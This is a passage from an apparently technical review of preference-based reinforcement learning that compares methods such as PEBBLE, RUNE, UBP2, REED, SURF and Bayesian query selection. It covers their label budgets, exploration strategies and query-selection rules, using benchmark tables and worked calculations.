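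Much of the gap between 1,400 and 50,000 queries comes from the shorter manipulation clips. The larger budget has 36 times as many queries but only about 7 times as many labelled steps (own calculation). A later paper from the same research group, *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022), used 50-step clips on Meta-world. On Drawer Open, PEBBLE succeeded in 94% of attempts with 5,000 queries and 98% with 10,000. These budgets contain 500,000 and 1,000,000 labelled steps, exactly as many as the 25,000 and 50,000 shorter queries in the original experiments (own calculation).

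Differences between the tasks probably explain the remaining factor of 7. Lee and colleagues randomised the starting and goal positions, so the reward model had to learn how the gripper, object and goal relate to each other in any position, whereas a walking robot has the same target speed in every episode. Manipulation also has stages. The arm must reach the handle before it can pull, and labels about reaching give the reward model little information about pulling. Metcalf and colleagues add that observations on Meta-world are very similar to one another. An arm moving freely above a table produces many slightly different clips, but few involve the object, and a bonus for unfamiliar states doesn't favour those few.

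Manipulation does not always need a lot of feedback, however. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, PEBBLE learned to close a door in all five runs with 1,000 queries. That is 100,000 labelled steps, fewer than the 140,000 in the largest locomotion budget (own calculation). Closing a door takes only a push, with no grasp and little precision. The difficulty of the task matters more than whether the robot has an arm or legs.

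### What each part of PEBBLE contributes

To separate the effects of relabelling and exploration, Lee and colleagues trained Quadruped with 1,400 queries and added the techniques one at a time. Relabelling significantly improved performance. Adding exploration then sped up learning and raised final performance. They attribute the benefit of exploration to the variety of behaviour the teacher sees, which can lead to a reward model that gives better guidance along the way.

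The test covers only one task, probably the one where exploration helps most. The four-legged robot has many more joints than the planar Walker, so random actions are less likely to produce behavior worth judging. The experiment that added exploration to the 2017 method found no such improvement on Cheetah.

Lee and colleagues also varied the clip length on Quadruped and found that the agent learned more from feedback on longer clips than on single steps. As in the 2017 test of single frames, some of the advantage comes from having more labelled steps per query. In a third ablation, the method of choosing queries made a difference on Quadruped but not on the simpler robots.

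### Trials with human trainers

For behaviours outside the benchmarks, Lee and colleagues answered the queries themselves. They watched one-second clips and spent at most an hour on each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Queries | Answering time at 3–5 seconds each (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Cart swings a pole | 50 | 3–4 minutes |
| Hopper does a backflip | 50 | 3–4 minutes |
| Quadruped waves a front leg | 200 | 10–17 minutes |
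| Walker walks on both legs | 200 | 10–17 minutes |

Trainers could also get variations on request, such as waving a different leg or spinning in the opposite direction. This is some evidence that their answers shaped the robot's behavior, since a movement that exploration produced by chance would not have changed to match what they wanted.

DMControl's own reward had produced a one-legged walk in Walker because its formula has no term for using both legs. In the Walker trial, the researchers used 200 human answers to get a more natural two-legged walk. A scripted teacher could not have produced this result, since it would have chosen whichever clip scored higher on the flawed formula. The trial also gives a rough estimate of how many answers such a correction takes, provided the person can see what is wrong and judge it in a one-second clip.

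The drop from the 900 queries that Christiano and colleagues used for the backflip to 50 does not establish an eighteenfold improvement, because too much else changed. The 2017 agent learned with TRPO from 1.5-second clips, and the two teams had different trainers and presumably different ideas of an acceptable flip. Both teams reported how many queries they used for a successful demonstration, not the smallest number that would have worked, and 300 might have been enough in 2017. The results also lack a common score, because the evidence in both cases is a video. A controlled comparison would have the same people train both algorithms at several query budgets, without knowing which was which, and would score the flips by a rule fixed in advance.

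*RIME* came closer to that design in 2024, though it used PEBBLE as the older method. Five students from unrelated fields, who knew nothing about robotics and were told only the objective, taught Hopper to flip on a budget of 100 labels. Each student trained a PEBBLE agent and a RIME agent at the same time, and the program shuffled the clips so that nobody knew which agent a pair came from. The RIME agents learned consecutive backflips, while the PEBBLE agents did significantly worse.

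The students disagreed with a hand-written backflip reward on nearly 40% of the pairs. Some of those answers may have been reasonable, since the reward function is only one idea of a good flip, but an algorithm that treats every label as correct can't separate differences of opinion from mistakes. The results from fifty answers by the people who built the algorithm are therefore a poor guide to what fifty answers from a newcomer would achieve. Each student spent about five minutes labelling, or about twenty including the waits between sessions, so the number of answers also understates the time a trainer has to set aside.

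### Exploration guided by the reward model

PEBBLE's bonus stops when the labels start. Liang and colleagues continued exploring during training with a method called RUNE, which directs the agent towards behaviour that the reward model is unsure about. It adds the disagreement among the three reward networks to their average prediction:

$$r_t^{\text{total}} = \hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t,a_t) + \beta_t\, \hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t,a_t).$$

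If the networks predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for a step, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.24. With the starting weight of 0.05, the bonus is 0.012 (own calculation). This favours uncertain behaviour when the options are nearly equal, but is too small to override a clear preference. The weight shrinks during training. Steps on which the networks disagree are probably covered by few labels, so visiting them also provides useful clips for the next session.

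The table gives the success rates that Liang and colleagues report for PEBBLE with and without RUNE, averaged over five runs with a scripted teacher.

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 10,000 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Door Unlock | 5,000 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
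| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Door Open | 4,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Door Open | 2,000 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Door Close | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Door Close | 500 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Window Close | 1,000 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Window Close | 500 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

RUNE is never worse than PEBBLE here, and on several tasks it does as well with half the queries as PEBBLE does with the full number. But these differences are based on few runs. PEBBLE's result on Door Close with 500 queries, a mean of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.40, is what four complete successes and one complete failure would give, in which case a success in the failed run would have closed the gap.

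Later tests by other groups were less favourable to RUNE. Metcalf and colleagues compared it with PEBBLE on five tasks, at two label counts each, and both methods averaged 46% of the reference. RUNE scored nearly twice as high as PEBBLE on Quadruped with 500 labels, but about a third lower on Button Press. In the *RIME* experiments with wrong answers mixed into the labels, RUNE scored below PEBBLE on all six tasks, even though the researchers had tuned its decay rate for each one. Wrong labels could plausibly cause this by making the networks disagree about behaviour that isn't worth exploring.

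*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has the agent plan its exploration. The agent learns a model of how the world responds to its actions and uses it to predict possible futures. It then picks actions predicted to bring high reward or resolve uncertainty about the reward, the physics or the long-term value. There is no separate exploration stage. On ten Meta-world tasks, with a scripted teacher and budgets common in the literature, UBP2's success rate averaged 76% over training, against 61% for RUNE. The gains were largest on hard tasks such as Drawer Open, where UBP2 scored 78% and RUNE 36%. Both scored above 90% on easy tasks such as Door Close.

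Uncertainty about the reward, the part of UBP2 that most resembles RUNE, mattered least. Removing it lowered the average only from 76.1% to 75.5%, while removing uncertainty about the physics lowered it to 69.8%. On these tasks, the agent apparently gained more from learning how its actions affected the objects than from learning what the teacher preferred. Nabail and colleagues mainly compare methods at equal label budgets, so their results show better behaviour for the same number of labels but don't establish how many labels one could save.

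### Learning the reward from unlabelled experience

Relabelling lets the policy reuse old experience, but PEBBLE's reward model still learns only from the clips someone has judged. Metcalf and colleagues train the reward model on the rest of the buffer too. Their method, Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics (REED), trains part of the reward network to predict an internal description of the next state from a state and an action. This needs no labels, so it can use every stored step. A single linear layer on top then learns the reward from the comparisons. The network learns from the stored steps which actions have similar outcomes, so it needs labels only to learn which outcomes the teacher likes.

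They tested two versions that score the predictions differently. The distillation version pulls each prediction towards the true next state. The contrastive version also has to pick that state out from others. The table shows average returns over ten runs, as a share of the reference.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
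| Walker-walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah-run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah-run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | collapsed | 0.49 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 | collapsed | 0.65 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | collapsed | 0.21 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 | collapsed | 0.47 |

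In their abstract, Metcalf and colleagues claim that their method does as well with 50 labels as existing methods do with 500. By these figures, that is true on Quadruped. On Walker and Cheetah, the better version with 50 labels reached 89% and 81% of PEBBLE's score with 500 (own calculation), which is still a large saving in labels. They also report in the abstract that 50 labels are enough to reach 83% of the reference performance, but in the results table that number belongs to a rival method, Meta-Reward-Net, on Quadruped.

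The gains on manipulation are smaller, and the distillation version failed there completely. Successive observations are so similar that the network could make nearly perfect predictions by representing every state the same way, and a reward model built on that representation can't distinguish good behaviour from bad. Unlabelled experience helps most when it is varied, which is another reason to explore well.

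### The handover from exploration to labels

PEBBLE loses some of what it learned while exploring. It keeps the policy but resets the critic, and the reward model starts from random values. In tests with 30% wrong labels, *RIME* found that performance on Walker and Quadruped dropped sharply when training switched to the learned reward, so part of the early budget went to recovering that performance.

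To address this, RIME trains the reward model during exploration to predict the exploration bonus, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The policy, critic and reward model are then consistent at the handover, so the agent can keep all three. On Walker with 10% wrong labels, this change alone raised PEBBLE's return from 749 to 821 over five runs. With 30% wrong labels, the return rose from 431 to 483. The change made little difference on Button Press. The RIME paper reports that it helped most when labels were scarce, which is also when a wasted feedback session does the most harm.

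### Other ways to explore first

*Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, sorts training without a task reward into three families: curiosity about outcomes the agent can't predict, discovery of distinct skills, and wide coverage of states. PEBBLE's bonus belongs to the coverage family. *S-EPOA* (2024) uses skill discovery instead, on the grounds that people can compare clips of two different skills more easily than clips of two similar movements. *PB2* (2025) trains a population of policies with a coverage bonus, so that the clips come from several agents that behave differently. *SENIOR* (2025) keeps the unsupervised start, then steers further exploration towards the kinds of states preferred in the labels.

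Two theoretical papers support exploring before querying. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) has the agent explore without reward, then queries the teacher about the region it has explored. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) goes further and collects all its experience before the first label. Several people could then answer queries in parallel without waiting for the agent, and the same experience could be used to teach several tasks.

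Christiano and colleagues found that labels collected only at the start gave poor results, but their early clips came from an untrained policy. The theory requires exploration that covers every feature the reward might depend on. Ten thousand steps of exploration with a coverage bonus are unlikely to include a good walk, so PEBBLE and its successors still spread their queries over training.

*LEMUR* (2026), which learns several objectives from several teachers, still uses PEBBLE's original bonus, the log distance to the $k$-th neighbour, before its first query. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) also starts with unsupervised exploration. It warns that the agent may behave undesirably at this stage because it has received no feedback yet, but keeps the stage because its experiments run in simulation. On a physical robot, a bonus for unfamiliar states would also reward collisions and falls,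 so the queries saved at the start would have to be weighed against damage done before anyone could label it as bad.

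## Choosing which comparisons to ask, and when

After 200 episodes on Walker, an agent's stored experience contains about 18 billion possible pairs of 50-step clips (own calculation), of which PEBBLE queried about 1,400. Choosing these pairs carefully takes computing time but no human time. In published experiments, it helped on harder tasks, made little difference on easier ones and occasionally did harm. There is a stronger case for spreading queries over training.

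### The ideal query

The best query is the one whose answer is expected to improve the agent most. Let $V(\mathcal D)$ be the return an agent would earn after training on the labels $\mathcal D$. The expected value of information of a query $Q$, with possible answers $y$, is

$$\text{EVOI}(Q) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid Q)\, V(\mathcal D \cup \{(Q,y)\}) - V(\mathcal D).$$

Suppose the agent would now earn a return of 600. Under the model, there is an 80% chance that the teacher prefers the first clip, which would change nothing, and a 20% chance that the teacher prefers the second, which would correct a mistake and raise the return to 700. The query is then worth 0.2 × 100 = 20 points on average (own calculation).

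Christiano and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both call this the ideal, but neither team computed it. Lee and colleagues explain that it requires an average over all the trajectories the updated policy might produce. A program would have to refit the reward model and retrain the policy for each possible answer to each candidate query. With 700 queries, ten candidates for each, and two possible answers per candidate, that means 14,000 training runs (own calculation). The return also depends on the true reward, which the agent is still trying to learn.

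### Three affordable rules

The usual substitutes need only the reward model's predictions, or nothing at all:

- Uniform sampling draws pairs at random.
- Disagreement sampling picks the pairs on which several reward models differ most. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those with the highest variance across their three networks.
- Entropy sampling picks the pairs whose answer the model finds hardest to predict. Lee and colleagues added this rule and made it PEBBLE's default.

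The entropy of a yes-or-no answer that is yes with probability $p$ is $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. It is highest, at 1 bit, when $p$ is one half.

In the following example, three reward models each predict the probability that the teacher will prefer the first clip of a pair (own calculation).

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Model 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Model 3 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
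| Average | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Standard deviation | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Entropy of the average | 1.00 bit | 0.88 bits |
| Information gain | under 0.001 bits | 0.36 bits |

Uniform sampling is equally likely to pick either pair. Entropy sampling picks A and disagreement sampling picks B.

The last row shows information gain, a more refined rule that some newer work uses. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions, which for pair B is 0.88 − 0.52 = 0.36. On pair A, all three models give each answer a 50% probability, so neither answer would favour one model over another. On pair B, at least one model is badly wrong, and the answer is evidence about which one.

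Pair A may also be a poor question for a person. If the clips are about equally good, a person will call a tie or guess, while a scripted teacher still picks the one with the higher total reward. Entropy sampling therefore probably looks better with scripted teachers than it would with human judges.

Choosing comparisons by disagreement has a different weakness. Three small networks can differ on a strange movement just because they started from different random weights. Christiano and colleagues call their disagreement rule a crude approximation.

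### Where selection helped

To test their rule of choosing queries by disagreement, Christiano and colleagues replaced it with random selection on the simulated robots, using 700 scripted labels and five runs. On some tasks, the agents did better with random queries than with the same number chosen by disagreement.

Lee and colleagues compared all three rules in PEBBLE, with 1,400 scripted labels and ten runs per rule. Disagreement and entropy sampling both beat uniform sampling on Quadruped, but not on Walker or Cheetah. In Meta-world, the rule hardly mattered for closing a drawer or opening a window, but the two uncertainty-based rules generally beat uniform sampling on the other four tasks.

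A likely reason is that random pairs are less often useful on hard tasks. Few Meta-world clips involve the object, so comparing a random pair seldom gives the reward model any information about the goal. Almost any two clips of a planar walker differ in speed or posture, so uniform sampling is a sensible default for such robots, and it doesn't require an ensemble.

### Queries about behaviour the agent has outgrown

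All these rules measure uncertainty about the reward or the answer, which isn't the same as how useful a query is to the agent. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this mismatch wastes much of the feedback. A query can look informative because it improves the reward model overall, but concern behaviour that the current policy no longer produces. The label then makes the model more accurate in states the agent doesn't visit and does little for the next policy update.

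Suppose a Walker has learned to stand and is taking its first steps. The reward networks may still disagree about two ways of thrashing on the ground, and disagreement sampling would keep selecting them for comparison. The agent would gain more from a comparison of two clumsy steps, even if the networks disagreed less about those.

Reusing old experience makes the problem more likely. The 2017 system drew its clips from the trajectories the policy was currently training on, so they were never far out of date. A replay buffer also holds the behaviour of every earlier policy. If only the last 20 of a buffer's 200 episodes resemble what the agent does now, a uniformly drawn pair has a 1% chance of showing current behaviour in both clips, which amounts to one or two pairs in a session of 140 queries (own calculation).

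Hu, Li and colleagues propose drawing the clips from recent experience and giving recent experience more weight when the agent trains. They report that this substantially reduces both the feedback and the simulator steps needed. However, labels on recent behaviour alone give the reward model little information about better behaviour that the agent has not yet found, so the method works best when something else makes the agent explore.

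### When to ask

After the first quarter of their queries, which covered an untrained policy, Christiano and colleagues asked the rest at a rate proportional to

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps so far. The rate falls to half its starting value after 2 million steps and to a quarter after 6 million. With a budget of 700 and a run of 10 million steps, about 203 of the remaining 525 queries would come in the first 2 million steps and about 53 in the last 2 million (own calculation). The aim was to have a usable reward model early and still keep some labels for states the agent would reach later.

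The contractors kept to this schedule only roughly. Christiano and colleagues suspected that, in the Atari experiments, bursts of labelling had concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations. This may partly explain why human labels did somewhat worse there than scripted ones, so planning for an even pace of labelling is worthwhile.

Later systems ask for comparisons in sessions at fixed intervals until the label budget is used up. The table gives the settings from Lee and colleagues and from Nabail and colleagues, and shows roughly when in training the labels run out.

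| Experiment | Budget | Queries per session | Steps between sessions | Budget spent after (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, Walker | 1,400 | 140 | 20,000 | 200,000 steps |
| PEBBLE, Quadruped | 1,400 | 70 | 20,000 | 400,000 steps |
| PEBBLE, Door Open | 10,000 | 64 | 2,400 | 375,000 steps |
| PEBBLE, Drawer Open | 50,000 | 128 | 4,800 | 1.9 million steps |
| UBP2, Door Close | 500 | 12 | 2,500 | 104,000 steps |
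| UBP2, Hammer | 10,000 | 50 | 2,500 | 500,000 steps |

Sessions are convenient for a person, who can answer a batch and leave. But they weaken query selection, because the program picks a whole batch before it learns from any of the answers. If the networks disagree about one kind of lunge, many of the 140 most uncertain pairs may show that lunge, and answers after the first few add little information. Smaller, more frequent sessions reduce this repetition but interrupt the person more often.

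Asking for every comparison at the start, the most extreme schedule, did poorly in the 2017 experiments and could lead to bizarre behaviour. Christiano and colleagues give an example from the video game Pong rather than from a robot. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of movements.

Asking everything first can still work when stored data already include good behaviour, and some of the newer work does so.

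### UBP2: optimistic planning and optimistic queries

Besides planning the agent's exploration, *UBP2*, from June 2026, chooses which clips the teacher sees. At each step, the planner looks for a sequence of $H$ actions that maximises

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\mu^r_t + \lambda_r\sigma^r_t + \lambda_d\sigma^d_t\big) + \gamma^H\big(\mu^q_H + \lambda_q\sigma^q_H\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mu^r$ is the predicted reward and $\mu^q$ is the predicted value of everything after the planned steps. The terms $\sigma^r$, $\sigma^d$ and $\sigma^q$ are the uncertainties about reward, physics and value, and the program adjusts their weights $\lambda$ during training. The planner looks 7 or 11 steps ahead, depending on the task. In each of six rounds, it samples 512 action sequences and moves its search towards the best 64. The agent then takes only the first action and plans again. Once the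 label budget is used up, the agent stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy.

To choose queries, the program cuts 10-step clips from the replay buffer and scores each candidate pair by

$$\text{score} = \operatorname{mean}(p) + \operatorname{std}(p),$$

where $p$ is each reward model's probability that the first clip is better. It ranks all the candidates from across the buffer together and asks about those at the top.

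The formula only loosely fits Nabail and colleagues' description of it as favouring clips with high predicted reward and high uncertainty. The probability depends only on the difference between the two clips' rewards, so two high-reward clips can score the same as two low-reward ones. The score also depends on the order of the clips. Pair B in the earlier example scores 0.70 + 0.32 = 1.02, but 0.62 with its clips swapped. If every model predicts a 99% chance that the first clip will be preferred, the pair scores 0.99, although the answer would add almost no information (own calculation).

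The rule nevertheless did well in the Meta-world tests, where a scripted teacher answered between 500 and 10,000 queries per task. The main baselines were RUNE, another model-free method called Meta-Reward-Net, and a version of UBP2 without any of its optimistic parts. The scores are success rates averaged over training.

| Method | Average over ten tasks | Sweep Into | Door Unlock | Door Close |
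|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBP2 | 76.1% | 36.4% | 85.8% | 97.8% |
| UBP2 without optimistic query selection | 69.3% | 11.2% | 76.0% | 96.0% |
| Same models, no optimism at all | 62.6% | 1.1% | 85.2% | 95.6% |
| Meta-Reward-Net | 61.6% | 28.3% | 65.6% | 94.2% |
| RUNE | 60.8% | 35.5% | 56.1% | 91.5% |

Query selection accounts for 6.8 points of the 13.5-point gap between the full method and the version without optimism. As with PEBBLE, it made little difference on an easy task such as Door Close. The large gain on Sweep Into is less certain, because the ablations used only five runs and the standard errors there were around 10 points.

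Nabail and colleagues also tried disagreement sampling and entropy sampling in place of their own rule on some of the harder tasks, and both did worse. Entropy sampling, which PEBBLE uses by default, had a success rate of only 0.1% on Door Open. This suggests that a query rule tuned with one learner may not suit another.

UBP2 chooses clips from the whole buffer, which goes against the advice to ask about recent behaviour. This may matter less for UBP2 because its planner sends the agent to states where the models are uncertain until the labels run out. Nabail and colleagues did not compare their rule with one restricted to recent clips.

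When the agent had to learn from camera images, the model-free baselines beat the method on Cheetah. In theory, the method's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks as training goes on, but the proof assumes better-calibrated uncertainty estimates than neural network ensembles are known to give.

### Bayesian estimates in place of an ensemble

Disagreement among three or five networks is a rough measure of uncertainty, and training several networks takes time. Bayesian methods instead keep a probability distribution over the weights of one network. Weights that explain the labels well get high probability, and a wider distribution means more uncertainty about the weights remains after seeing the labels.

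Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, do this only for the network's last layer. They train the reward model as usual, then measure how sharply the loss rises when the last layer's weights move away from their best values. The steeper the rise, the fewer other values would fit the labels almost as well. This technique, the Laplace approximation, gives a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights.

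Their query rule first draws one set of weights from this distribution and takes the candidate that scores best under it. It then looks for a rival. One criterion favours strong rivals, and the other favours rivals for which the outcome of the comparison is most uncertain. The program standardises both scores and mixes them:

$$J_\alpha = \alpha\, S_{\text{strong}} + (1-\alpha)\, S_{\text{uncertain}}.$$

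In 38 runs on a two-dimensional problem, giving equal weight to a rival's uncertainty and its strength ($\alpha = 0.5$) required the fewest queries. Using only one of the two criteria was less efficient.

In their numerical experiments, Cercola and colleagues used the method to search for the minimum of the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a narrow curved valley. They mention no human judges for these experiments, and they did not test the method on a simulated robot. The baseline was preferential Bayesian optimisation, an older method that models the hidden score with a Gaussian process and slows sharply as comparisons accumulate.

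In two dimensions, the new method ended with 44% less error than the baseline, on average over five runs. The baseline completed only about 850 queries in the ten hours allowed. In ten dimensions, the baseline ran out of memory after 650 queries, while the new method used its full budget of 4,000.

These results show that a neural reward model scales better than a Gaussian process, but not how much the query rule contributes, because the numerical experiments don't test the same network with random queries. Searching for one best point is also easier than control, where a reward model has to rank behaviour along a whole trajectory.

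In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (September 2026) tested their method, PreferenceEKF, much closer to continuous control. It builds on the finding that a network can often learn a task by moving its weights in far fewer directions than it has weights. A reward model for Hopper with two layers of 64 units has about 5,000 weights, so a full table of how their uncertainties relate would have 25 million entries. With 200 directions, the table has 40,000 (own calculation).

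The method works as follows:

1. Train the network on 8 labelled pairs and save 200 snapshots of its weights along the way.
2. Find the 200 main directions in which the snapshots vary.
3. Represent the uncertainty about the weights as a bell-shaped distribution over those directions.
4. Draw 100 reward models from the distribution and ask the query with the highest information gain.
5. Update the distribution with the answer, and return to step 4.

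The update is an extended Kalman filter, a method that engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. It compares the predicted answer $\hat y$ with the actual answer $y$ and shifts the mean $\mu$ of the distribution:

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + K(y - \hat y).$$

The gain $K$ is large when the weights are uncertain and the answer is reliable. For a single weight with variance 0.07, answer noise of 0.07 and a prediction that changes one for one with the weight, the gain is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.07) = 0.5. If the model predicted 0.6 and the answer is 1, the weight increases by 0.2 and its variance halves (own calculation). The filter doesn't have to revisit earlier labels, so training ran about five times faster than with an ensemble of five networks.

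Zhou and Biyik tested it on 12 tasks from a collection of stored robot and maze data, with 12 runs each. They allowed 60 queries after the 8 warm-up labels, all about pairs of 50-step clips. At three to five seconds an answer, a person would need three to six minutes (own calculation). A program gave the answers, and roughly 5% to 15% of them were wrong. They measured how well the reward model predicted preferences on 3,000 unseen pairs, averaged the results over the labelling process and put them on a common scale.

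On that scale, Zhou and Biyik found PreferenceEKF 0.05 better than the ensemble, 0.21 better than a Laplace approximation of the whole network and 0.25 better than dropout, which imitates an ensemble by switching off random parts of one network. All three differences were statistically clear. A sampling method that models uncertainty only in the last layer did about as well as PreferenceEKF but took over 40 times as long.

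Choosing the queries contributed little to this result. PreferenceEKF with information gain beat PreferenceEKF with random queries by only 0.01, which could be chance (p = 0.077). Choosing queries added 0.12 for the ensemble. With random queries for both, switching from the ensemble to PreferenceEKF would therefore gain about 0.16 (own calculation). On these tasks, a reward model that learns more from each answer mattered more than a better choice of queries. PreferenceEKF also often predicted preferences much better than the other methods after the warm-up labels alone, so part of its lead came before the first chosen query.

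Better predictions did not produce better behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, the policies from all five methods performed similarly, either matching policies trained on the true reward or doing slightly worse.

The filter is hard to tune in practice because performance was sensitive to all of its noise settings, and someone with 68 labels has few to spare for tuning. In a separate test with labels from crowd workers, none of the methods predicted preferences well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to disagreement among the workers, whose different standards do not fit a single bell-shaped distribution. They say they designed the method to learn from one person.

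## Getting more from each label with unlabelled clips

Even when a program chooses its queries well, nearly all the pairs of clips in the replay buffer remain unlabelled. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) labelled some of those pairs with the reward model's predictions and trained the model on them alongside the real labels. With equal numbers of queries, SURF beat PEBBLE on every task tested. The paper's larger claim is that SURF cut the number of queries roughly sixfold on one task, but that reduction nearly disappears when one counts labelled steps instead. Another group found no gain on locomotion.

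### Pseudo-labels and the confidence threshold

SURF changes only how PEBBLE trains its reward model. At each feedback session, it draws unlabelled pairs at random from the buffer, 100 for every labelled pair if the whole budget is under 1,000 queries and 10 otherwise. For each unlabelled pair, the answer with the higher probability under the reward model becomes the pseudo-label, $\hat y$. SURF trains on the pseudo-label only if that probability is above a threshold $\tau$, which is 0.99 or 0.999 depending on the task.

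Let $\ell$ be the cross-entropy loss for one pair. The combined loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SURF}} = \mathbb E\Big[\,\ell(\sigma_l^1,\sigma_l^2,y) + \lambda\,\ell(\sigma_u^1,\sigma_u^2,\hat y)\;\mathbb 1(\hat P_{\max} > \tau)\Big],$$

where $l$ marks a labelled pair and $u$ an unlabelled one, and $\hat P_{\max}$ is the probability of the likelier answer. The factor $\mathbb 1(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 in the main experiments. Each training batch has four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one, because many of them fail the threshold.

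If the model gives the teacher's answer on a labelled pair a probability of 0.73, that pair contributes 0.31 to the loss. An unlabelled pair contributes nothing if the model gives its likelier answer a probability of 0.90, and 0.005 if that probability is 0.995 (own calculation).

A small difference in predicted reward per step is enough to pass a threshold of 0.99. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted probability exceeds $\tau$ once the gap between the two clips' summed rewards exceeds $\log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$, which is 4.6 for a threshold of 0.99 and 6.9 for 0.999. Over 50 steps, these gaps average only 0.09 and 0.14 per step, on a scale where predictions run from −1 to 1. Over the 60 steps in SURF's clips, they average 0.08 and 0.12 (own calculations). A model that slightly overrates one posture in every frame can therefore give a clip a 99.9% probability of being preferred.

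A pseudo-label that barely passes the 0.99 confidence threshold also changes the model little, because its gradient is 1% of the largest possible value (own calculation). Pseudo-labels still have an effect because there are so many of them and because SURF trains on altered versions of the clips.

### Temporal cropping

The alteration is temporal cropping. For each pair of 60-step clips, the program picks a length between 45 and 55 steps and cuts a stretch of that length from each clip, starting at a separate random point in each. The stretches must be equally long because the model compares rewards summed over steps. The label stays the same, on the assumption that a person who prefers one clip would also prefer a slightly shorter or shifted version of it.

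A single pair can yield 1,441 different cropped pairs (own calculation). They overlap heavily, so they are worth far less than 1,441 answers, but they make it harder for the network to memorise the labelled clips.

For unlabelled pairs, SURF computes the pseudo-label from the full clips and trains on the crops, so the model learns to be as confident about the crops as it was about the full clips. If a gap of 4.6 is spread evenly over 60 steps, a 45-step crop has a gap of 3.4 and a probability of 0.97, so the gradient is about three times as large as for the full pair (own calculation).

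On Walker with 100 queries, Park and colleagues compared cropping with two other ways of altering a clip. Multiplying the states by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 helped, but less than cropping, and adding random noise to the states made performance worse. Combining either method with cropping was no better than cropping alone. Cropping improved PEBBLE at every range they tried, up to 20 steps either side of the middle length, although 20 steps did slightly worse than 10.

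### Results at equal query counts

The main experiments used a scripted teacher and five runs per setting. PEBBLE and SURF had the same number of queries, and both chose them by disagreement. On six Meta-world tasks, the budgets ranged from 400 queries for Window Open to 10,000 for Hammer. SURF beat PEBBLE on all six tasks. On four of them, including Window Open, it also matched SAC trained on the true reward. PEBBLE did much worse on Window Open with 400 queries.

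SURF also did significantly better than PEBBLE on Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped, with 100 or 1,000 queries depending on the task. Park and colleagues describe these budgets as a few minutes of human time. That is fair for 100 queries, which take 5 to 8 minutes at three to five seconds per answer, but 1,000 queries take 50 to 83 minutes (own calculation).

On Walker, SURF was better at every query budget tested (50, 100, 200 and 400), and its advantage was largest at 50 and 100. This is expected, since a model with plenty of real labels has less to gain from guessed ones.

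Pseudo-labels and cropping each helped when added to PEBBLE alone, and the combination did best, in tests on Walker with 100 queries, Window Open with 400 and Hammer with 10,000. Cropping is easier to adopt because it needs no threshold and no unlabelled pairs.

The settings for pseudo-labels need more care. On Walker, lowering the threshold to 0.95 hurt performance, and raising the number of unlabelled pairs per labelled pair from four to seven hurt it slightly. The researchers suspect that the model then overfits to the unlabelled data. The weight $\lambda$ mattered more than either, and they note that tuning it further could improve the results. Each such trial on a new task requires another training run and, unless the old labels can be reused, new ones.

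A last experiment used camera images of 84 by 84 pixels instead of the simulator's numbers, and DrQ-v2, an algorithm designed for learning from images, instead of SAC. With 200 queries, SURF did about as well on Walker as DrQ-v2 trained on the true reward. Park and colleagues used a milder version of SURF for this task, cutting the weight of the pseudo-labels to a tenth and cropping the clips by at most six steps.

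### Recounting the sixfold saving

Park and colleagues also compare SURF with the original PEBBLE experiments by Lee and colleagues. SURF matched SAC on Window Open with 400 queries, while the original PEBBLE experiments used 2,500. But the two papers' appendices give different clip lengths. The table adds the PEBBLE agents that Park and colleagues trained themselves.

| Window Open | Queries | Steps per segment | Labelled steps (own calculation) | Compared with SAC on the true reward |
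|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, original experiments | 2,500 | 10 | 50,000 | matched |
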